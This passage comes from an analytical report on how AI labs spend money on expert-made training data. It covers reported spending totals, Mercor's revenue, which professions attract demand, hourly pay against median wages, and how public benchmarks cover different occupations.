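Buying a fifth of the answers at random produced almost no improvement, while CARE gave the largest model 95% of the improvement that came from buying them all. Some of that advantage came from discarding doubtful questions. The random purchases also worked better when the researchers trained on the bought answers without the majority answers.

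The method suits questions with short answers that a program can count. Eight replies to a frightened patient will all be worded differently, so there is no majority to find, and a lab would need another way to detect where its model is confidently wrong. The researchers also had all the answers already and revealed each one when CARE selected its question, whereas a lab buying answers from physicians would have to pause training at each step until they arrived, or choose the questions in advance, when it knows less about which mistakes the model will make.

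## What is known about where the money goes

No AI lab appears to have published how it divides its spending on experts between domains, so nobody outside the labs can say what share goes to programmers, physicians or lawyers. Nor can outsiders estimate how labs respond to the higher price of a useful attempt in medicine. The available evidence is indirect and consists of a few reported totals, the finances of one large seller, rankings by people in the trade, job advertisements, and a count of the occupations that public tests cover.

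### How much labs spend altogether

In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI would spend about $1 billion that year on human experts and environments. Morgan relays in *Will OpenAI Be a Threat to Salesforce’s Agentforce?* that OpenAI expected the cost to reach $8 billion by 2030, which implies growth of about 50% a year. Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending about $1 billion over the following year, though the company may have spent more or less. Barber and Denain say that sum was for environments alone, so it may leave out much of what Anthropic pays for rubrics and preference labels.

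PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes another set of OpenAI forecasts in which, by contrast, the cost of training data falls from $500 million a year to $200 million. These forecasts may be older or cover a different kind of data, such as licensed text. Until someone establishes which costs each set includes, the $8 billion figure is a weak guide to spending in 2030.

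Estimates for the whole industry differ by at least a factor of two. *Feeding the machine* reports that insiders put the 2025 total above $10 billion and thought about five companies paid most of it, which would be nearly $2 billion each. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a Time magazine estimate of about half that for each major lab.

The revenues of the largest known sellers also add up to less than $10 billion. Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, Scale AI expected about $2 billion in 2025, and Mercor's 2025 revenue works out to about $360 million. Even if Surge AI doubled its revenue in 2025, smaller sellers and the labs' own data teams would have to account for more than half of the $10 billion. The sellers' figures are also uncertain. *Feeding the machine* gives Scale AI's reported revenue for 2024 as $870 million, while Kourabi and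 Patel put it above $1.4 billion.

Lu also cites Grand View Research, a market research firm, which valued data collection and labelling at $3.77 billion in 2024 and expected growth of 28.4% a year. That implies about $4.8 billion for 2025, less than half of what the insiders estimated, even though the category includes simple labelling as well as expert data. It seems safe to say only that labs spent several billion dollars on human-made data in 2025.

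Expert data is still a small part of a lab's costs. OpenAI spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026), so $1 billion spent on expert data would have been about 5% of that. A lab that badly wanted better medical data could probably afford it but might lack the staff to manage the work. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" but that managing them and controlling quality is hard. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, disagrees about the supply. According to Dagens PS, he says that labs want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can provide, though his company benefits from looking oversubscribed.

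### What one seller's accounts show

The best public record of actual payments comes from Mercor. The Information saw financial documents showing that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or about $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor's largest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

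Mercor's gross revenue includes the money it passes on to its experts, about two-thirds of the total according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. By August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day (*The work of helping AI destroy work*, The Star, 2026), an average of about $133 each. At Mercor's average rate of $105 an hour, as reported in *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* (CBS News), that would pay for about 38,000 hours of work a day, or an hour and a quarter per contractor. Most of them probably have another job, or work for Mercor only on some days.

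News reports often quote a larger number, the run rate, which multiplies a recent month's revenue by twelve. Mercor's was $2 billion in June 2026. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that it had reached $3 billion by the end of October. When a company grows this fast, its run rate is well above what customers paid over the past year. The growth itself is real enough, and Mercor is not the only example. Handshake AI's run rate rose from about $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion by April, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI가 일자리 뺏는다더니…의사·변호사 몸값 더 뛰었다, 왜?*

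None of these figures is broken down by profession, and even a breakdown of Mercor's revenue could mislead. Mercor mainly recruits individual professionals, while Mechanize and many smaller firms sell finished software tasks. If labs buy much of their coding data from such firms, Mercor's sales would overstate the share of spending that goes to law and medicine. Mercor's customers also change. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026, so Mercor's revenue doesn't include any data Meta buys now.

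The accounts will also become less informative about labs. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announces new funding for Mercor at a valuation of $20 billion and describes the company's push to sell to ordinary companies that want to train and test their own models. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects model builders to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

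### Which domains attract the most money

People in the trade agree that software is the domain most in demand. Vendors told The Verge in 2025 that finance and consulting came next. They said law was popular but had so far been harder to verify, which made it less suitable for reinforcement learning. Physics, chemistry and mathematics were also in demand. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel likewise found that coding environments were the most sought after, though they noted that spending on photography, music and design had increased.

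The Verge's vendors explained their ranking by saying that demand is greatest at "the sweet spot of verifiability and economic value". One of Barber and Denain's interviewees similarly said that labs care about what is valuable and what they can quantify. This is close to the opposite of the hypothesis. If the vendors are right, weak supervision deters labs from spending on a domain unless it is valuable enough to compensate.

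Consulting shows that value can outweigh verifiability. *Feeding the machine* points out that no universal test can determine whether a consulting analysis or a legal brief is good, yet the vendors ranked consulting above law. This may be partly because consultants and bankers produce spreadsheets, which are easier to check than advice.

These three rankings are not independent, because the informants all work in the same small industry and Barber and Denain take some of their prices from Kourabi and Patel's newsletter. It is also unclear whether "in demand" refers to dollars, hours or the number of requests. But nobody in the trade has publicly given a different order at the top, and software's lead is at least consistent with what DeepSeek and other labs report about their training data.

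Enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports, are the hardest category to place because they are a type of task rather than a profession. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected rapid growth there, while some thought mathematics was losing ground. Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* reports that in 2026 labs were paying startups to build copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel. The Information's 2025 report mentions training on Cerner, a program for health records, alongside Salesforce. If a nurse designs a task in which the model must enter a new allergy in a patient's record, a program can check whether the entry is correct. A lab might reasonably count the cost as medical spending, although the task is one of the most checkable parts of medicine.

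Evidence from 2026 shows what kind of work labs are buying but does not rank the domains again. By February, Scale AI was working mostly on reinforcement learning, according to Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026). In July, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a startup that builds environments. CBS News found openings for experts as varied as air traffic controllers, improv actors and litigators, and interviewed Robin Palmer, a screenwriter who spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots to write. This variety does not show that money has moved away from software, because a lab may hire very few people in some of the professions it advertises for.

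A rough estimate puts the cost of the 700,000 reviews by OpenAI's physicians at $10.5 million to $32 million, assuming that each review took 5 to 15 minutes and that physicians were paid $180 an hour, the middle of Mercor's advertised range for them. That is about 1% to 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on experts and environments in 2025 alone. At the same rate, writing 5,000 rubrics the size of HealthBench's would add only $9 million if each took ten hours. OpenAI may buy far more medical data than it has disclosed, but the work it has made public would not make medicine one of the largest items in its budget.

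The evidence on total spending goes against the hypothesis. Most of it comes from sellers, but total spending is the only sense of "concentrated" in which anyone has ranked the domains.

### Spending that sellers do not see

How a lab buys its data affects how much of its spending outsiders can see. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. They think it wants many competing suppliers to bring prices down. Anthropic's main interest is still code, but it has been buying more for biology and for computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs by clicking and typing.

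OpenAI buys from fewer companies but spends more overall, according to Kourabi and Patel. It has bought hundreds of website replicas, which cost about $20,000 each. At that price, 500 replicas would cost $10 million, another small part of $1 billion. OpenAI is also building its own team to produce human data, and xAI has hired "AI tutors" directly since it began. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams choose their own environments, mostly for coding and computer use.

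One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". A lab that does the work itself avoids the seller's profit margin and keeps its plans secret. It may also have better experts than any vendor, particularly in AI research. Labs employ many more programmers than lawyers or physicians, so their in-house work probably involves software more than law or medicine. For example, vendors' revenue would not include the time of the DeepSeek engineers who supplied coding tasks. The ranking by vendors may therefore understate how much labs spend on code.

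Users also provide data. A programmer who rejects a model's suggestion and writes a better line has produced something close to a preference label and a demonstration. The maker of Cursor, a coding tool, has noted that its users produce the kind of data labs pay for, according to *Feeding the machine*. Google can observe how hundreds of millions of people use its document and spreadsheet software, though Kourabi and Patel think office politics has delayed its use of this data for training.

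User data replaces data that a lab would otherwise buy, but it still contains expert judgement, which programmers supply without being paid by the lab. Companies can collect this data most easily where professionals already work inside an AI product. That is more common in programming than in medicine, where patient privacy is also an obstacle. Total spending on code data could therefore fall even if the model learned from more programmers than before.

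Sellers have their own reasons to misrepresent where labs spend. A company that recruits professionals benefits if labs believe they need every profession, and a company that sells coding environments benefits if labs believe software matters most. The agreement on software is more convincing because it includes both kinds of vendor.

### Expert hours behind each scored attempt

No lab reports how many hours of expert work it buys for each scored attempt. The public figures for single tasks don't show whether coding tasks or rubrics take more expert time, because both can take anything from almost none to ten hours or more.

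How much expert time a lab spends per training attempt in coding, compared with medicine, depends mostly on how many automatically made tasks it mixes with the expert-made ones. Suppose a lab trains on 25,000 automatically made coding tasks and 1,000 that took an engineer ten hours each. The average is about 23 minutes of expert time per task. If its medical rubrics take ten hours each and it uses every task for the same number of attempts, a medical attempt uses 26 times as much expert time as a coding attempt.

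If each rubric takes 17.7 minutes, as in the study by Shah and colleagues, a medical attempt uses slightly less expert time than a coding attempt.

The hypothesis is more plausible on this measure than on total spending. Medicine and law have nothing like the millions of software bug fixes that come with tests, although model-drafted rubrics reduce expert hours in the domains that would otherwise need the most. To settle the question, a lab would have to publish its expert hours and number of attempts by domain.

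### Hourly pay

Advertised rates seem at first to favour the hypothesis. In October 2026, recruiters offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170, but software engineers no more than $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. CBS News found a listing that offered psychiatry experts up to $350.

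Lawyers and physicians are well paid in any job, though, so the table compares advertised rates with median US wages for May 2024 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, converted to hourly pay. The software rate comes from PYMNTS, and the others are the ranges that Dagens PS found in Mercor's advertisements.

| Profession | Advertised rate per hour | Median US wage per hour | Highest rate as a multiple of the wage |
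|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | $110–$250 | At least $115 | At most 2.2 |
| Lawyers | $60–$150 | About $73 | 2.1 |
| Finance experts | $60–$180 | About $49 (financial analysts) | 3.7 |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | About $64 | 1.9 |

The highest rates data companies pay are about twice the ordinary wage in medicine, law and software, even though software is much easier to check. Finance has the largest multiple, but the comparison is unfair because data companies recruit investment bankers, who earn more than a typical financial analyst. Arshom Foroutan, a physician who works for Mercor, told Fast Company that the hourly rate was the same as for medical work, according to Dagens PS. Contractors also pay for their own insurance and are not paid for any time between projects, so the real premium is smaller than these multiples.

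Some individual rates are harder to explain in this way. A civil rights attorney on $400 an hour earns more than five times the median lawyer's wage. That rate may be closer to what such a lawyer charges clients, and a lab that urgently needs a rare specialist may pay a very high rate for a few hours. The online comment that drew a television writer to Mercor mentioned $150 an hour, more than four times the median wage of about $35 for writers and authors. If that rate were typical, the largest premium would be in the field where grading is hardest. But the figure comes from a single comment, and Mercor hires from Hollywood, where pay is well above the national median.

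Advertisements are also a poor guide to what people earn. In 2025 data from the hiring company Deel, 30% of AI trainers earned $15 to $20 an hour and only 6% earned more than $100, according to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*. These figures include simple labelling as well as expert work. In the United States, median hourly pay was $50 for men and $30 for women, a gap with no obvious connection to how well a program can check the work.

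Advertised pay can vary more between platforms than between professions. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that different platforms advertise for similar work. On 4 December 2026, the median in a combined category for law, medicine and finance was $300 at Surge AI, 12.5 times the $24 at Volga Partners. The highest rates for physicians and software engineers in the table differ only by a factor of about two. The platforms may want people with very different experience, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean they pay different rates for the same expert. Even so, comparing a lawyer's rate on one platform with a programmer's on another could give almost any result, depending on which platforms were chosen.

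Pay is weak evidence about supervision, because most of the pay differences between professions disappear after adjusting for what the experts could earn elsewhere. Each exception is based on a single advertisement.

### The work that public tests leave out

The coverage of public tests hints at which professions labs ignore, something spending figures cannot show. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* starts with 29 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. A language model matched each test prompt to the job tasks in O*NET, a US government database that divides work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered.

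| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Arts and media | 13 of 40 | 33% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Only 208 occupations and 924 tasks met the standard. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

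Mercor's own analysis suggests that money influences which tasks benchmarks cover. Among tasks that AI is similarly able to affect, those in occupations with a larger total wage bill were more likely to be covered. Difficulty of checking could explain why healthcare is covered less than computing, but not why law, which is also hard to check, is covered nearly as well as computing. Within law, the benchmarks test many of the tasks that lawyers do but almost none of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is often more routine and should be easier to check.

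The healthcare figure is also lower than it would be under other rules. Mercor included only benchmarks in which the model carries out a task, which excludes tests of answering questions or giving advice, such as HealthBench. HealthBench probably contains more physicians' work than any other public test. O*NET also lists many medical specialties separately, and many healthcare jobs involve physical work that a language model cannot do.

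For computing, however, the table understates the gap in the number of tests. Mercor limited the number of benchmarks for each job family because software engineering was so heavily over-represented. Mercor calls the results provisional. It also sells tests and training data, so it gains if labs see large gaps to fill.

Labs may be spending on work that public tests don't cover, because they have private tests and buy training data that nobody else sees. But Scale AI's head of research told The Verge that developers use the company's tests to find where their models are weak and need more data, which Scale AI hopes to sell them. If no test covers the work of a court clerk, a lab is less likely to notice that its model does that work badly and pay a clerk to help fix it.

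Results on existing tests suggest that open-ended work is falling further behind. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One would expect this if labs spend most where they can check the answers, but also if they spend the same amount on both, because a dollar can buy more improvement on a task with a sound checker. The gap could even widen while labs spend more on open-ended work, if the rubrics they buy stop being useful after a few hundred attempts.
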